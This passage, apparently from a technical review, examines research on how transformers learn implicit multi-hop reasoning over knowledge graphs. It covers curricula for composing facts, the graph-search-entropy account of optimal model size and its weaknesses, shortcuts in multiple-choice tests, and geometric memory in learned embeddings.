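Shorter compositions provide that signal. Wang, Nichani and colleagues prove that if training proceeds from compositions of one step to two, four, eight and so on, the number of examples needs to grow only polynomially. The same holds if the training data mix all these lengths from the start. Yao and colleagues found that order mattered more in practice. When training moved from two-hop to three-hop to four-hop questions, the model needed only 100,000 four-hop questions, plus 132,000 easier ones, instead of two million. Mixing the same questions helped only modestly. Both results can hold because a polynomial number can still be very large, and the tasks and models differ.

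Yao and colleagues' own theorem is about depth, not data. They found that their trained model looked up the bridge entities one after another in successive layers. They then proved that for some sets of relations, a transformer with L layers, H attention heads, d hidden units and p bits of precision can answer k-hop questions only if

$$L\ge\frac{k}{8pdH}$$

The proof assumes that the attention pattern doesn't depend on the starting entity. It gives one party the relations and another the starting entity, and counts how many bits the network can carry from the first party to the second.

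For a model the size of theirs, with 16-bit numbers, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the bound is too weak to matter in practice for four hops. In the experiments on the small dataset, a model with three layers reached 96% accuracy on two-hop questions, 55% on three-hop and 38% on four-hop. With five layers, the figures were 100%, 100% and 95%. Depth doesn't always have to grow in proportion to the number of hops. Wang, Nichani and colleagues construct a transformer that solves their task with log₂ k + 1 layers by joining pairs of steps in parallel, then pairs of pairs, but it must be much wider as k and N grow.

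### Regularities that random tables exclude

Chang and colleagues chose random tables to isolate learning by substitution, and they describe two other ways a model can generalise. It can use a property of a function, for example that the order of two inputs doesn't matter, that one input is irrelevant, or that a relation can be reversed. It can also reuse a function learned in one position when the same function appears in another. In a knowledge graph, "parent of" means the same thing in the first hop as in the second, so a model that shares the computation between hops might apply a fact in a position where it never saw that fact used. Chang and colleagues ruled this out in their two-hop experiments by using a different table for each hop.

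Real facts have many regularities of both kinds, and others too. For example, neighbouring countries tend to lie in the same region. The theorem therefore applies to facts that have to be learned one by one, and a model may need fewer examples when facts follow a pattern. The classification also makes the coverage principle hard to refute, because Chang and colleagues attribute any success outside coverage to one of the other mechanisms. Testing the principle requires a task that excludes those mechanisms in advance.

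The tables also stay the same from training to test, so the model never has to carry out a new sequence of operations. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) studied this harder problem in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, using small transformers that applied sequences of functions, such as sorting a string or extracting its vowels. Models trained only on final outputs seemed to handle new sequences when the training data contained another sequence with the same overall effect, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero when the researchers removed all such equivalents.

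## How large a model a graph requires

In the coverage experiments, extra parameters did little to reduce the amount of data a model needed. Xinyi Wang, who led the path-aggregation work, has since studied how many parameters a model needs to infer a given graph's missing facts as well as any model can. *Do Larger Language Models Imply Better Reasoning?* (Wang, Panda and colleagues, 2025) reported that each graph has a best model size and that models larger than this perform worse. The final version, *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (2026), claims less about larger models and adds two theorems.

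### Graphs grown from hidden rules

The models use the architecture of Llama, Meta's family of open models, and range from 0.3 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Each training example is one triple, written in random ID numbers that are spelled out character by character. The researchers trained the models on one real graph, FB15K-237, and many artificial ones.

To grow an artificial graph, a program first draws random rules, each with two to four relations. It avoids circular sets of rules, in which a relation helps to imply itself. The rules also limit which relations can meet at an entity. The program then adds entities one at a time and links them to existing ones by preferential attachment, so an entity with twice as many edges is twice as likely to get the next one. This produces a few highly connected hubs. At intervals, the program looks for paths that follow a rule and adds the edges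 they imply.

The program doesn't add every implied edge. With the default setting in Wang and colleagues' code, it continues along each matching edge with probability 0.2, so each search produces the implied edge of a two-step path with probability 0.04 and that of a four-step path with probability 0.0016. Repeated searches add more of these edges, but many never enter the graph. The hidden rules are therefore more like the neighbour rule for France than the strict rule for grandchildren, because a model that applies them perfectly will also predict facts that the graph lacks.

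The training set is a sample of the finished graph. In most experiments, half of the training triples are deducible, meaning a rule implies them. The 1,000 test triples are also deducible, and the training set contains the facts needed to infer each one. Each test gives the model a head entity and a relation, and the model chooses the tail from ten options, nine of which are random wrong answers. The researchers measured accuracy and test loss, which is the average negative log-probability of the right tail.

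### The U-shaped curve

On FB15K-237, the training loss fell steadily as models grew. The test loss fell and then rose, while accuracy dropped only slightly for the larger models. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to excessive memorisation.

Memorisation can raise this loss without making the model worse at ranking the options. Suppose the graph lists four actors for a film and the training set contains three of them. The training loss on these triples is lowest when the model gives each of the three a probability of 1/3 and the fourth zero. A larger model can get closer to this minimum, which makes its test loss on the fourth actor very high. But the other three actors are not among the ten options, because each question has only one correct answer. The model can still choose the fourth actor if it gives random entities even lower probabilities. This may be why the loss shows the U-shape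 more clearly than the accuracy does.

The researchers then varied the artificial graphs and the length of training:

| What they varied | Range | Best model size | Best performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | up to 10,000 | shrinks, then stable after 4,000 | unchanged |
| Triples sampled from the same kind of graph | 10,000 to 100,000 | grows | improves |
| Rules | 5 to 50 | little change | peaks at 20 rules |
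| Relations | 10 to 100 | grows | generally improves |
| Deducible share of training triples | 0.1 to 0.9 | grows, then levels off | improves, then levels off |
| Entities, with triples in proportion | 1,000 to 10,000 | grows | gets worse |

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can confuse real rules with accidental correlations when there are too few rules, and that the test triples require too many kinds of inference when there are too many. They explain the benefit of extra relations similarly, saying that even relations no rule uses help to separate real patterns from accidental ones.

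Longer training did not raise the best accuracy, although every test triple follows from the training set. This may be because the graph includes only some of the triples that the rules imply. If a rule leads from an entity to five possible tails and the graph contains only two of them, the model cannot determine from the rule which two.

These comparisons used the same number of training steps for every graph, so triples from smaller graphs were repeated more often. With 10,000 steps of 1,024 examples, each triple appears about 100 times in training if the set has 100,000 triples and about 1,000 times if it has 10,000. All model sizes also used the same learning rate, which may have suited some sizes better than others.

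### From a harmful excess to a sufficient minimum

According to the first version's abstract, "overparameterization can impair reasoning performance due to excessive memorization". The third version, *Do Larger Language Models Generalize Better?* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025), limits this warning to implicit reasoning. By 2026, the title and the question had changed. In slides for a talk that March, Wang describes training for many steps with early stopping and then finding the smallest model that reaches the best loss.

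Early stopping means using each model at the point in training where its test loss was lowest. A large model that first learns the rules and then becomes overconfident about memorised facts is therefore evaluated on its earlier performance. If its lowest loss matches a smaller model's, the smaller model is sufficient, but the larger one is no worse. The newer claim is therefore compatible with the usual view that extra parameters do no harm if the model is trained well. The U-shaped curve shows only that larger models can do worse under a particular training procedure, in this case one without weight decay (a common way to limit overfitting).

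### Measuring the complexity of a graph

Wang and colleagues introduced graph search entropy to predict the best model size from the graph alone. It measures, in bits, how uncertain a random traversal of the graph is. The calculation starts with the adjacency matrix A, in which A_ij is 1 if an edge joins entities i and j, and 0 otherwise. In the long run, each extra step multiplies the number of possible walks by about λ, the largest eigenvalue of A. The greatest possible uncertainty per step, called the entity entropy rate, is therefore log₂ λ bits.

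A walk that chooses uniformly among the edges at each step usually falls short of this maximum. Burda, Duda and colleagues (2008), in *Localization of maximal entropy random walk*, constructed a walk that reaches it. If ψ is the eigenvector that belongs to λ, with its squared entries adding up to 1, the probability of stepping from i to j is

$$S_{ij}=\frac{A_{ij}}{\lambda}\,\frac{\psi_j}{\psi_i}$$

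This walk is more likely to step to entities with many possible continuations. As a result, all walks of the same length between the same two endpoints are equally likely. Over a long walk, the fraction of time spent at entity i is ψ_i². The 2025 paper leaves out the square, and without it the fractions don't add up to 1.

The next stage concerns relations. For each entity i and relation r, add up the probabilities of all the steps from i that use an edge labelled r, and call the total S^r_ir. The relation entropy rate is the average uncertainty about which relation the next step uses:

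$$H^r(G)=-\sum_i \psi_i^2\sum_r S^r_{ir}\log_2 S^r_{ir}$$

Graph search entropy adds the two rates and multiplies the sum by the number of entities, N_e:

$$H(G)=N_e\left(\log_2\lambda+H^r(G)\right)$$

For a small example, take France, Belgium and Western Europe in a chain, with the first edge labelled "neighbour of" and the second "located in", and let the walk follow both edges in either direction. The largest eigenvalue is √2, and the rest of the calculation is:

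| Entity | ψ | Fraction of time, ψ² | Next step | Uncertainty about the relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1/2 | 1/4 | Belgium, probability 1 | 0 bits |
| Belgium | 1/√2 | 1/2 | France or Western Europe, probability 1/2 each | 1 bit |
| Western Europe | 1/2 | 1/4 | Belgium, probability 1 | 0 bits |

The entity rate is log₂ √2 = 0.5 bits per step, because the walk spends half its time at Belgium, the only place with more than one possible next entity. The relation rate is 1/2 × 1 = 0.5 bits, so the total is 3 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 3 bits.

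The walk makes just one choice at Belgium, however: it follows either "neighbour of" to France or "located in" to Western Europe. Once we know the next entity, the relation adds no information, so the true uncertainty of a step is 0.5 bits and the formula counts it twice. If both edges had the same label, the total would be 1.5 bits. The formula therefore gives a higher total when the labels are more varied, even when they make the walk no harder to predict.

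Edge direction also matters. If the walk could only go from head to tail, it would stop at Western Europe, λ would be 0 and the logarithm would be undefined. *Generalized optimal paths and weight distributions* (2020) notes that the squared-eigenvector formula holds for undirected networks and that directed ones raise further difficulties. Knowledge graphs are directed, so applying the formula requires either treating every edge as two-way or finding the stationary distribution by another method.

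Hubs strongly affect the result. Burda and colleagues showed that on a large grid with a few missing links, their walk spends nearly all its time in the largest roughly circular region with no missing links. In a knowledge graph, the corresponding region is probably the neighbourhood of a large hub. A hub with 100 neighbours has λ = 10, or 3.3 bits per step, while a long chain has about 1 bit per step. If we attach a chain of 10,000 entities to the hub, λ hardly changes, but the formula counts 3.3 bits for every entity in the chain. The entity part of the total is then about 34,000 bits, compared with about 10,000 if we measure the hub and the chain separately.

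### Two theorems about the smallest sufficient model

The 2026 version defines the optimal size as the smallest number of parameters with which a model can get within ε of the best possible test loss. N* is the optimal size with no limit on training time, and N*_t is the optimal size when training may last at most t steps. Theorem 3 states that N*_t converges to N* as t grows, provided that every model smaller than N* stays at least ε + Δ above the best possible loss, for some Δ > 0, however long it trains.

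The proof uses early stopping, so a model's recorded loss never rises. Given enough steps, a model of size N* comes within the tolerance, while the gap Δ keeps smaller models outside it. The proof needs a slightly looser tolerance than it states, because a model whose loss approaches the edge of the tolerance without reaching it may not qualify after any finite number of steps. Since parameters come in whole numbers, convergence means that N*_t eventually equals N*. The theorem doesn't show how many steps this takes, and it doesn't imply that models above the optimal size do worse.

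Theorem 4 links the optimal size to the graph:

$$N^*(G)=\Theta(H(G))$$

The symbol Θ means that, for large graphs, the optimal size lies between two constant multiples of the graph search entropy. The theorem has three assumptions:

- Because the IDs are random, what a model learns about one entity doesn't help it to compress what it must store about another.
- A model with N parameters can hold a number of bits at most proportional to N.
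- For each head entity x, a short list of numbers is enough to reconstruct the probabilities of its possible tails from a shared set of patterns. The length of the list is at most αH(Y | X = x) + β, where H(Y | X = x) is the uncertainty about the tail Y and the constants α and β are the same for every entity.

Both halves of the theorem largely restate their assumptions. The proof works with C(G), the sum of H(Y | X = x) over all head entities. When expanded, the first assumption means that a nearly optimal model must encode a number of bits at least proportional to C(G). The second assumption limits how many bits the parameters can hold, so the lower bound on size follows immediately. The upper bound uses a one-layer transformer whose attention retrieves the list for the current entity. But the assumption about short lists, which Wang calls "realizability at entropy cost" in the slides,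 already guarantees that the lists will fit in a number of parameters proportional to C(G) plus the number of entities.

The remaining step, from C(G) to graph search entropy, is the weakest. The proof cites two assumptions, S1 and S2, that the paper never states. From the way the proof uses S2, it must mean that a path of a given length has an uncertainty proportional to the rate in the formula. The proof then treats the uncertainty of the whole path as the uncertainty of its endpoint, but the endpoint can be certain even when the path is not. In the Countries graph, for example, France has many three-step paths through a neighbour and that neighbour's region, and they all end in Europe.

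C(G) also doesn't measure how many parameters a model needs to store facts. In a graph that contains only countries and their capitals, each country has exactly one capital, so once we know the graph, H(Y | X = x) is zero for every country, and so is C(G). A model still needs parameters to store which city belongs to which country. The construction accounts for these with additional terms for the number of entities and possible answers, but the theorem drops those terms. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that a tighter result needs further conditions, such as a minimum amount of uncertainty for every head entity. The graph of capitals doesn't meet that condition.

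### What 124 parameters per bit means

The theorems don't give the constants, so Wang and colleagues estimated them by experiment. They calculated the graph search entropy of their artificial graphs, trained models of additional sizes near each optimum, and fitted a straight line relating the best model size to entropy. The line has a slope of about 124 parameters per bit (R² = 0.85). FB15K-237, which they had left out of the fit, lies very close to it.

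This is reasonable evidence that larger and more varied graphs need larger models, but it doesn't show that graph search entropy is the right measure. The number of triples alone might predict the best size nearly as well, since it increases tenfold in two of the experiments and the best size grows in both. The 2025 paper doesn't compare the formula with simpler measures. One real graph is also too few to tell whether the line fits real graphs in general.

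Dividing 1 by 124 gives 0.008 bits per parameter, which Wang and colleagues describe as the amount of information a model can reliably reason over. They contrast this with the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024) found for memorised facts in an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*. Reasoning would then seem to need about 250 times as many parameters per bit as memory does. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives other estimates for memorised information, which reach 3.6 bits per parameter.

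But the two figures measure different things. Allen-Zhu and Li generated random facts about imaginary people and counted the bits needed to write those facts down. If a birthplace is one of 200 equally likely cities, learning it adds log₂ 200 = 7.6 bits. Graph search entropy measures the uncertainty of a walk through a graph that is already known. Wang and colleagues point out this difference, but in their slides they still conclude from the two figures that reasoning is far more demanding.

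The number of bits a model holds per parameter depends heavily on how the graph's information is counted. As a rough example, suppose an artificial graph has 10,000 entities and 100,000 triples, and its entity and relation rates add up to 10 bits. Its graph search entropy is 100,000 bits, so the slope implies a model of 12.4 million parameters. But specifying the tail of a triple takes up to log₂ 10,000 = 13.3 bits, or up to 1.33 million bits for all the triples. By this count, the same model holds about 0.11 bits per parameter, 13 times the published figure.

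The conditions also differ. Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact to reach 2 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, as in the largest artificial graphs here, GPT-2 stored only 1 bit per parameter. The 2-bit figure is also a maximum, which they measured by giving models more facts than they could hold, and a model with the lowest test loss may be far below its capacity.

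In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) made a fairer comparison by measuring memory and two-hop reasoning in the same units. They invented up to 250,000 people, each with 17 random relations to other people and 4 other properties, such as an employer. Their models had between 250,000 and 15 million parameters. Each person has 17 × 21 = 357 possible two-hop questions, such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" A model could memorise all 357 answers for each person, or store each person's 21 facts and combine them.

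To answer a question such as who Bob's mother's boss is, a transformer may need a second copy of the facts in a later layer. Information passes through its layers in one direction, so after finding Bob's mother in an early layer, the model can't go back to that layer to look up her boss. Johnston and colleagues calculated how many bits the models would store with one copy and with two, and compared each total with model size. The results fitted two copies best, at close to 2 bits per parameter. When the models wrote out the intermediate step, one copy was enough. For one-hop questions, the researchers measured about 1.6 bits per parameter.

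By this measure, implicit reasoning roughly doubles the capacity each fact requires. The evidence is indirect, because it assumes that storage capacity is about the same for both tasks, and attempts to find the bridge entity in the models' internal activity failed. Completing a missing triple could require more, since the model must also find the rule, but nothing in either study suggests a factor of 250.

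Yao and colleagues found that the number of layers also matters for questions with several hops. In the scaling experiments, the 1.3-million-parameter model has two layers, while the 0.7-million-parameter model has four. Part of the difference in results between model sizes may therefore come from the number of layers rather than the number of parameters.

### How much the ten options give away

A model of any size may pass the multiple-choice test without following a rule. If a question asks where France is located, randomly chosen wrong options might include an actor, a film and a chemical. A model that has learned only that "located in" is followed by a region can eliminate all three. This resembles the relation–object shortcut, but the model needs to know only which answers are plausible, not which is most common.

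The artificial graphs allow the same strategy. With 100,000 triples and 100 relations, a relation has 1,000 triples on average, so at most 10% of the 10,000 entities can be its tails. Suppose a model eliminates every option that never appeared as a tail of the relation in training and guesses among the rest. If a fraction q of all entities remain possible, and the correct answer is one of them, its expected accuracy is

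$$\frac{1-(1-q)^{10}}{10q}$$

This is 65% at q = 0.1, compared with 10% for blind guessing, and 80% at q = 0.05. Relations that several rules imply may have more than 1,000 triples and so more possible tails, but preferential attachment reduces the number of distinct tails by giving many triples the same few.

Popularity also helps identify the correct tail, which is the endpoint of an edge and so is more likely than a random entity to be a hub. In the standard mathematical model of preferential attachment, always choosing the option with the most edges gives the right answer about 28% of the time. A language model could do better by combining popularity with the list of possible tails than by using either alone.

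These shortcuts could also explain why extra relations help. With 10 relations instead of 100, each relation has about 10,000 triples, and far more entities can be its tails. Random wrong answers then become harder to eliminate, so accuracy falls even if the model is no worse at applying rules. The shortcuts also lower the test loss, even though it doesn't depend on the wrong options. Narrowing 10,000 possible tails to 1,000 reduces it by ln 10 ≈ 2.3. The best model size could therefore depend partly on the capacity needed to learn which entities go with which relations.

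A harder test would take all its wrong options from known tails of the same relation and match them for popularity. Another check would remove from training one of the facts that a test triple depends on. If the model still chose the right answer just as often, it would not be using the rule.

### Why single triples work here

In 2024, Wang and colleagues got much worse results from single triples than from longer walks. The later models learned only from single triples, yet they appeared to infer missing facts.

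Scoring is a likelier explanation for the difference than the choice of graph, which can't fully account for it because both studies used FB15K-237. In the 2024 study, the model had to rank a correct tail above all the wrong ones among 14,505 entities, whereas the later test had only nine wrong options. If a model placed the right answer at a random position in the top 1% of entities, that same model would beat nine random wrong options about 96% of the time but rank the answer first among all entities less than 1% of the time.

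The 2024 models were also all the size of the smallest GPT-2 and used one token per entity, while the later study tried many sizes and spelled out each ID. The size used in 2024 might have been poorly suited to learning from single triples. The later study doesn't compare single triples with walks, so its models might have done even better if trained on walks.

On the artificial graphs, the share of deducible triples probably matters too, because a deducible triple serves as a composed example. If the training set contains "France located in Western Europe" along with the two facts that imply it, the model can learn the rule from all three, even though they appear in separate examples. With 50 rules and half of 100,000 triples deducible, there are about 1,000 such examples per rule. At a share of 0.1, there are about 200, and performance was worse. *How Do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?*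 also found that generalisation to the second hop depended on exposure to particular kinds of composed questions. However, a low share can't explain why single triples did badly on FB15K-237 in 2024, because the later study used the same real graph without adding deducible facts.

The assumption that a model can only aggregate paths it has seen written out is wrong if the later models applied rules, but it could still be right if they mostly eliminated implausible options. To find out which they did, researchers could train some models on single triples from FB15K-237 and others on five-step walks, keep the number of exposures to each triple equal, and score both groups against all entities and against nine random ones.

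## Unstated links from the geometry of learned embeddings

A model may also get unstated facts as a by-product of how it stores the stated ones. In an earlier example, a model's vector for France was the average of its neighbours' vectors, and one multiplication gave the same score as a sum over paths. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, found that models trained only on a graph's edges tend to arrange their vectors in a similarly informative way. Transformers with such vectors solved a path-finding task that seems almost impossible for a model that stores each edge separately.

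### A lookup table and a map

Let f(u)[v] be the score a model gives node v as the next token after node u, and let Φ(u) be the embedding of u. Associative memory is a lookup table of stated pairs:

$$f(u)[v]=\Phi(u)^{\top}W\,\Phi(v),\qquad W=\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\Phi(x)\Phi(y)^{\top}$$

Here E is the set of edges. The embeddings are random vectors nearly at right angles to one another, so Φ(u)·Φ(x) is close to zero unless u and x are the same node. The score is therefore high if the training data contain the edge from u to v, and close to zero otherwise. France's embedding is only a key for looking up its edges in W, and doesn't depend on facts about France, such as which continent it is in.

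Geometric memory has no separate table:

$$f(u)[v]=\Phi(u)\cdot\Phi(v)$$

The model factorises the full table of scores into the embedding matrix times its transpose. France's single vector has to score high with Belgium, Germany and Spain and low with Japan. It also has a meaningful score with entities that never appeared next to France in training, and that score tends to be higher when a short path connects the entity to France.

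### Where the extra scores come from

Take the chain of France, Belgium and Western Europe, ignore the relation labels and let both edges run both ways. The adjacency matrix of such a graph is a sum of components, one for each eigenvector e_k and its eigenvalue λ_k:

$$A=\sum_k\lambda_k\,e_k e_k^{\top}$$

This chain has eigenvalues √2, 0 and −√2, so only two components matter. The eigenvector for √2 is (1/2, 1/√2, 1/2), and the eigenvector for −√2 is (1/2, −1/√2, 1/2).

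| Pair | Top component | Negative component | Adjacency matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| France and Belgium | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| France and Western Europe | 0.35 | −0.35 | 0 |
| France and itself | 0.35 | −0.35 | 0 |
| Belgium and itself | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 |

The adjacency matrix entry for France and Western Europe is 0 only because the two components cancel. A model that keeps only the top component gives the pair a positive score, √2 × 1/2 × 1/2 ≈ 0.35, even though no training example contained that pair.

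The negative component, however, keeps the model from predicting "Belgium" after "Belgium", a sequence that never occurs in the training data. Without it, Belgium scores higher with itself than with France. Models that can represent negative components often learn them. Along some directions, neighbours then lie far apart and nodes two steps apart lie close together. This zigzag pattern mostly disappeared when Noroozizadeh and colleagues added an edge from each node to itself. A model that keeps the negative component in full still has the information about France and Western Europe in its vectors, but that information no longer appears in its scores, so some other part of the network has to extract it.

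A three-node chain is also too small to show distance. In a connected graph, the entries of the top eigenvector of A all have the same sign, so on its own it gives every pair a positive score, however far apart the two nodes are. Information about who is near whom comes from the eigenvectors that follow. Noroozizadeh and colleagues mostly use the matrix A − D, where D contains each node's number of edges. Its top eigenvector is constant, and the next ones, called Fiedler vectors, vary slowly across the graph. For a chain of seven nodes, the first Fiedler vector is proportional to

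$$(0.98,\ 0.78,\ 0.43,\ 0,\ -0.43,\ -0.78,\ -0.98)$$

With the middle node as the root, the graph has two arms of three nodes each. Multiplying the left end's value by that of the root's left neighbour gives 0.98 × 0.43 = 0.42, and multiplying it by that of the root's right neighbour gives −0.42. A model with this vector can therefore tell in one step which arm the end belongs to, although the end shares no edge with either neighbour of the root. Graph-drawing programs use the same eigenvectors as coordinates because they give adjacent nodes similar values, as *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) notes in a study of the vectors that models form from a prompt.

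### Long walks and Node2Vec

The top eigenvectors are also what remains of a graph after a long walk. The entries of A^ℓ count the walks of ℓ steps between each pair of nodes, and

$$A^{\ell}=\sum_k\lambda_k^{\ell}\,e_k e_k^{\top}$$

If one eigenvalue is 3 and another is 2, the first component outweighs the second by a factor of 1.5 after one step and 58 after ten. Dropping the smaller components therefore has a similar effect to taking many steps. Components with large negative eigenvalues also remain, but they change sign at every step. In the three-node chain, they reflect the fact that a walk from France to Western Europe must have an even number of steps.

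This gives a direct link to path aggregation. In a graph with only one relation, a rule is just a number of steps. If we count walks instead of taking their probabilities, a weighted sum over rules becomes

$$\sum_{\ell}w_{\ell}A^{\ell}=\sum_k\Big(\sum_{\ell}w_{\ell}\lambda_k^{\ell}\Big)e_k e_k^{\top}$$

The path sum has the same eigenvectors as A but different eigenvalues. A model can therefore produce the sum's scores by stretching its embeddings along some directions and shrinking them along others, without following a path when it answers.

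Node2Vec, an older method for embedding graphs, explicitly samples random walks and learns vectors that predict which nodes occur near each other on a walk. Its training data therefore already contain connections over several steps. Noroozizadeh and colleagues reduced the walks to a single step, so each training example pairs a random node with a random neighbour. This corresponds to the walks of length 1 in the path-aggregation experiments. On small graphs, the embeddings had 100 dimensions, more than the number of nodes, so their size did not limit the model to a few directions. On a ring of nodes, it still used only two, which is enough to draw the ring.

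They explain this through the update rule. Let V be the matrix of embeddings, F the table of training frequencies for each next node and P the model's current predictions. One step of gradient descent with step size η changes V by

$$\Delta V=\eta\,C\,V,\qquad C=(F-P)+(F-P)^{\top}$$

Each training step multiplies a direction in which C has eigenvalue λ by 1 + ηλ. At the start, if the random embeddings are large enough, each node mostly predicts itself, and the eigenvalues of C lie roughly between −4 and 0. With η = 0.01 and fixed eigenvalues, a direction at −4 would shrink to 2% of its size in 100 steps, while one at −0.1 would keep 90%. In practice, the eigenvalues rise towards zero during training, and those of the Fiedler vectors reach it first, so these directions stop shrinking while the others continue to shrink. The argument depends on an unproven observation that P and the embeddings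 keep the same eigenvectors throughout training. On some graphs, very long training could collapse the embeddings onto the constant vector.

Ordinary word embeddings have a similar structure. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) describes how methods such as word2vec learn the top eigenvectors of a table of how often words occur together, corrected for each word's overall frequency. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) explains that the number of dimensions sets how many eigenvectors these embeddings keep. The one-step Node2Vec model, however, drops most eigenvectors even when it has room for all of them. The spectral explanation therefore has a basis in natural text for word co-occurrence, but not for facts with named relations.

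### Finding an arm from its tip

The main experiment uses a path-star graph, in which many separate arms of equal length extend from one root. The model is given the leaf at the end of one arm and must write the path from the root to that leaf. Only the first step requires a choice, because each later node on the path leads to only one next node.

To make that choice with a lookup table, a model has to trace the path from the leaf back to the root, one predecessor at a time, before it writes anything. The final result alone gives almost no signal for learning such a chain of lookups, as with Wang, Nichani and colleagues' hidden reorderings.

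Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers on graphs with 5,000 or 10,000 arms and path lengths from 5 to 10. Some training examples were single edges, which together covered the whole graph. Others gave a leaf and its full path, but only for 75% of the leaves. For the remaining leaves, the model saw every edge of the arm but never the full path. On graphs of up to about 50,000 nodes, the transformer and Mamba, an architecture without attention, found the paths to these unseen leaves with up to 100% accuracy. Guessing the arm at random would succeed 0.01% of the time on the 10,000-arm graphs.

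Accuracy stayed as high as 100% on some graphs when the path examples contained only the first node, so the later nodes could not help. This may work because a leaf's embedding was closer to the first node of its own arm than to the first nodes of other arms. The model could then solve the task in one step by picking the neighbour of the root closest to the leaf. With embeddings frozen at random values, a transformer failed even after 50,000 passes through the data.

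The embeddings of the large graphs can't match the spectral description exactly, because a star with 10,000 identical arms has 9,999 equally important Fiedler vectors and the embeddings had only 384 or 784 dimensions. But 10,000 random directions in 384 dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so a model can give each arm its own direction and rarely confuse two arms.

This success is compatible with the large amounts of data that Yao and colleagues' four-hop questions required. Those questions needed so much data mainly because there were many possible relation sequences, whereas the path-star task has only one, the predecessor relation repeated.

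On the large graphs, the model needed each edge in both directions. With only root-to-leaf edges, it struggled even to write paths from leaf to root. With only leaf-to-root edges, it could write those paths on the smaller of these graphs, but it failed at the original task. A plain dot product can't represent direction, since Φ(u)·Φ(v) equals Φ(v)·Φ(u). But on very small graphs, edges in one direction were enough to produce a geometry, so the reversed edges may matter more for retrieving the information than for arranging the vectors.

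The same task is much harder when the graph is in the prompt. Each example then contains a newly labelled star, and transformers stayed at chance even with only 2, 10 or 20 arms. They quickly learned to predict each later node from the one before it, so only the first node still provided a training signal for the difficult choice. A model that memorises one star over thousands of passes can learn where each leaf belongs, but a model that gets a new star every time has to learn a search procedure, which is harder for gradient descent to find. This doesn't mean that facts in the weights are generally easier to combine. In ImplicitHop, large models combined facts far more reliably from the prompt than from their weights.

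### Why training would produce a map

A lookup table would fit the training edges just as well. Noroozizadeh and colleagues consider four explanations for the geometry and reject each:

- The path-finding examples might force the model to organise its vectors. But leaves still lay close to the first nodes of their arms when the researchers trained only on edges. After further training on the first node alone, such a model also reached high accuracy on unseen leaves, though only briefly.
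- The network might be too small for a lookup table. But earlier theory implies that a layer of width 400 can store about 160,000 pairs, more than the number of edges in the 50,000-node graph even when each counts in both directions. On tiny graphs, models with frozen embeddings memorised every edge.
- Gradient descent might take longer to find a lookup table. In fact, a wide network with frozen embeddings built one in two steps, while the geometry took 100 steps or more.
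- The geometry might be a shorter description of the data. On a sparse graph it isn't. By their count, a ring of 15 nodes takes about 59 bits as a lookup table and 87 as positions on a plane.

The evidence against the first explanation is the strongest, because the effect remains when the experiment removes the suspected cause. The fourth point applies only to graphs with about as many edges as nodes. FB15K-237 has about 21 triples per entity, and on a graph that dense a shared arrangement could well be shorter than a list. Compression may matter for real facts even if it can't explain the path-star result.

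The third point rules out only one way the optimizer could matter. In tests on a ring, a network whose embeddings started small learned a geometry without weight decay or dropout. With much larger starting values and the same low learning rate, it learned a pure lookup table. Raising the learning rate, adding weight decay and adding dropout each made the result more geometric again. The outcome therefore depends on the starting values and training settings, and explaining that dependence might solve the puzzle.

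*Generalization or Hallucination?* offers a candidate explanation, tracing the success of separate value and output matrices to gradient descent's preference for solutions with a small nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values), which fills in missing entries of a table in the simplest way. Noroozizadeh and colleagues reply that when the task is only to memorise edges, the table has no missing entries. They add that the preference might still operate, since the data determine which scores must be high but not their exact values, and they leave the question open. They also leave open how far deeper models mix the two kinds of memory. Their one-step Node2Vec analysis can't settle that, because the model has no middle layer to hold a normal lookup table.

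### From nearness to named relations

The closeness of two embeddings doesn't show how the entities are related. A map that places France close to Western Europe also places it close to Belgium's capital, and a dot product doesn't show that France is located in the first and not the second. Path aggregation has separate weights for each relation, but the formula for the simplest form of geometric memory has no term for the relation.

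In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) construct a model in which each subject's embedding is made up of blocks, one for each relation, and each block encodes the answer for that relation. A small feed-forward network reads the relation in the question and selects the right block. With N subjects and R relations, the embedding needs only about R log N dimensions. They also trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects with 16 relations, where 128 dimensions were enough for perfect recall when the embeddings were trained, compared with 512 when they were frozen. They then kept the trained feed-forward network fixed and wrote new random facts into the embeddings. The network retrieved many of these facts, so it had learned to select answers rather than to store them.

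But these facts are random, and none implies another, so the experiment shows that an embedding can hold named relations but doesn't show that a model can infer a missing one. For questions with k hops, the equivalent construction stores the answer to every possible sequence of relations, which takes about R^k log N dimensions. With 16 relations, two hops need 256 blocks instead of 16. The alternative is to look up one fact per layer, in layers whose width is proportional to the number of facts. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a model that doesn't write out its steps can't avoid this kind of trade-off. The trade-off doesn't arise in the path-star graph because the graph has one relation and its arms never meet.

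Pretrained models have some of this structure. Ravfogel and colleagues took facts from Wikipedia that each of three models could already recall, and fitted a linear map for each relation from the model's internal vector for a subject to the first token of the answer. The maps were right for 53% to 55% of new subjects, compared with 14% to 18% for always naming the most common answer. This shows that the information is present in a simple form, but it doesn't show that the models use it.

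### Approximate memory and false links

Embedding geometry represents a graph's edges less exactly than a list of them does. In the three-node chain, the top component gives France a score of 0.50 with Belgium, a true neighbour, and 0.35 with Western Europe, which shares no edge with France. In a softmax at temperature 1, these scores make Belgium only 1.16 times as probable as Western Europe. The Western Europe score looked like a useful inference, but it is an error if the question is which entities share an edge with France.

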